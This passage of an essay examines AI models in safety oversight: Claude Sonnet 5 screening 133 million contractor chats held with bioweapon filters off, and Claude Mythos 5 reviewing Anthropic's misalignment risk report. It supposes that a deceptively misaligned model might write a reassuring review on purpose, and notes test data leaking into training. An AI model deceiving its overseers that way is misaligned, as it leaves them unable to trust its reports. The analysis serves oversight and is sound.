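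Language models have a clearer advantage when there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

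No team could have read 133 million exchanges, so the search provided evidence that would not otherwise exist. But reading the flagged transcripts can reveal only false alarms, not the dangerous conversations the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, and even a large sample might contain no dangerous ones if they were very rare.

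### Claude's review of its own risk assessment

Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review opens with a disclosure of a conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models"). It took 24 minutes and fills about two pages of the report.

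Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but The Next Web lists three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although a less detailed account could have been published.

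The second criticism matters because a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being safe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* links Claude's review to a similar worry, that developers who know what they will measure tend to improve the measurement. Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worthwhile with more time.

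Claude did well on access, one of the four senses of independence. It could search the company's internal discussions, while Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had only the report when they reviewed the same section in October. An outsider with only the report could not have judged whether Anthropic could have published more about the redacted incident.

Claude did badly on the other three. It belongs to Anthropic, which produced the report under review, chose Claude's question and controlled publication. Claude owns no shares, but Anthropic trained it and has a financial interest in a favourable verdict. Claude's method may not have been independent either, because Mythos 5 was one of the two main models the section assessed. If training had left Mythos 5 with a blind spot about its own behaviour, the reviewer would probably have shared it.

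The review is also circular in a way that a human's would not be. Anthropic argues in the section that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. If that is false, Mythos 5 might have written a reassuring review on purpose. A trustworthy model and a deceptive one could both call the section "largely faithful", so the verdict does little to show which kind wrote it. The criticisms are more useful because people can investigate them. Anyone with access to the training records can find out whether the data-exclusion mechanism failed, regardless of why the model mentioned it.

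An outside body could make such a review more independent by using another developer's model, choosing the questions itself and publishing the full answer. It would need the same access to Anthropic's records, which only Anthropic can give. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports but had not done so when the August report came out.
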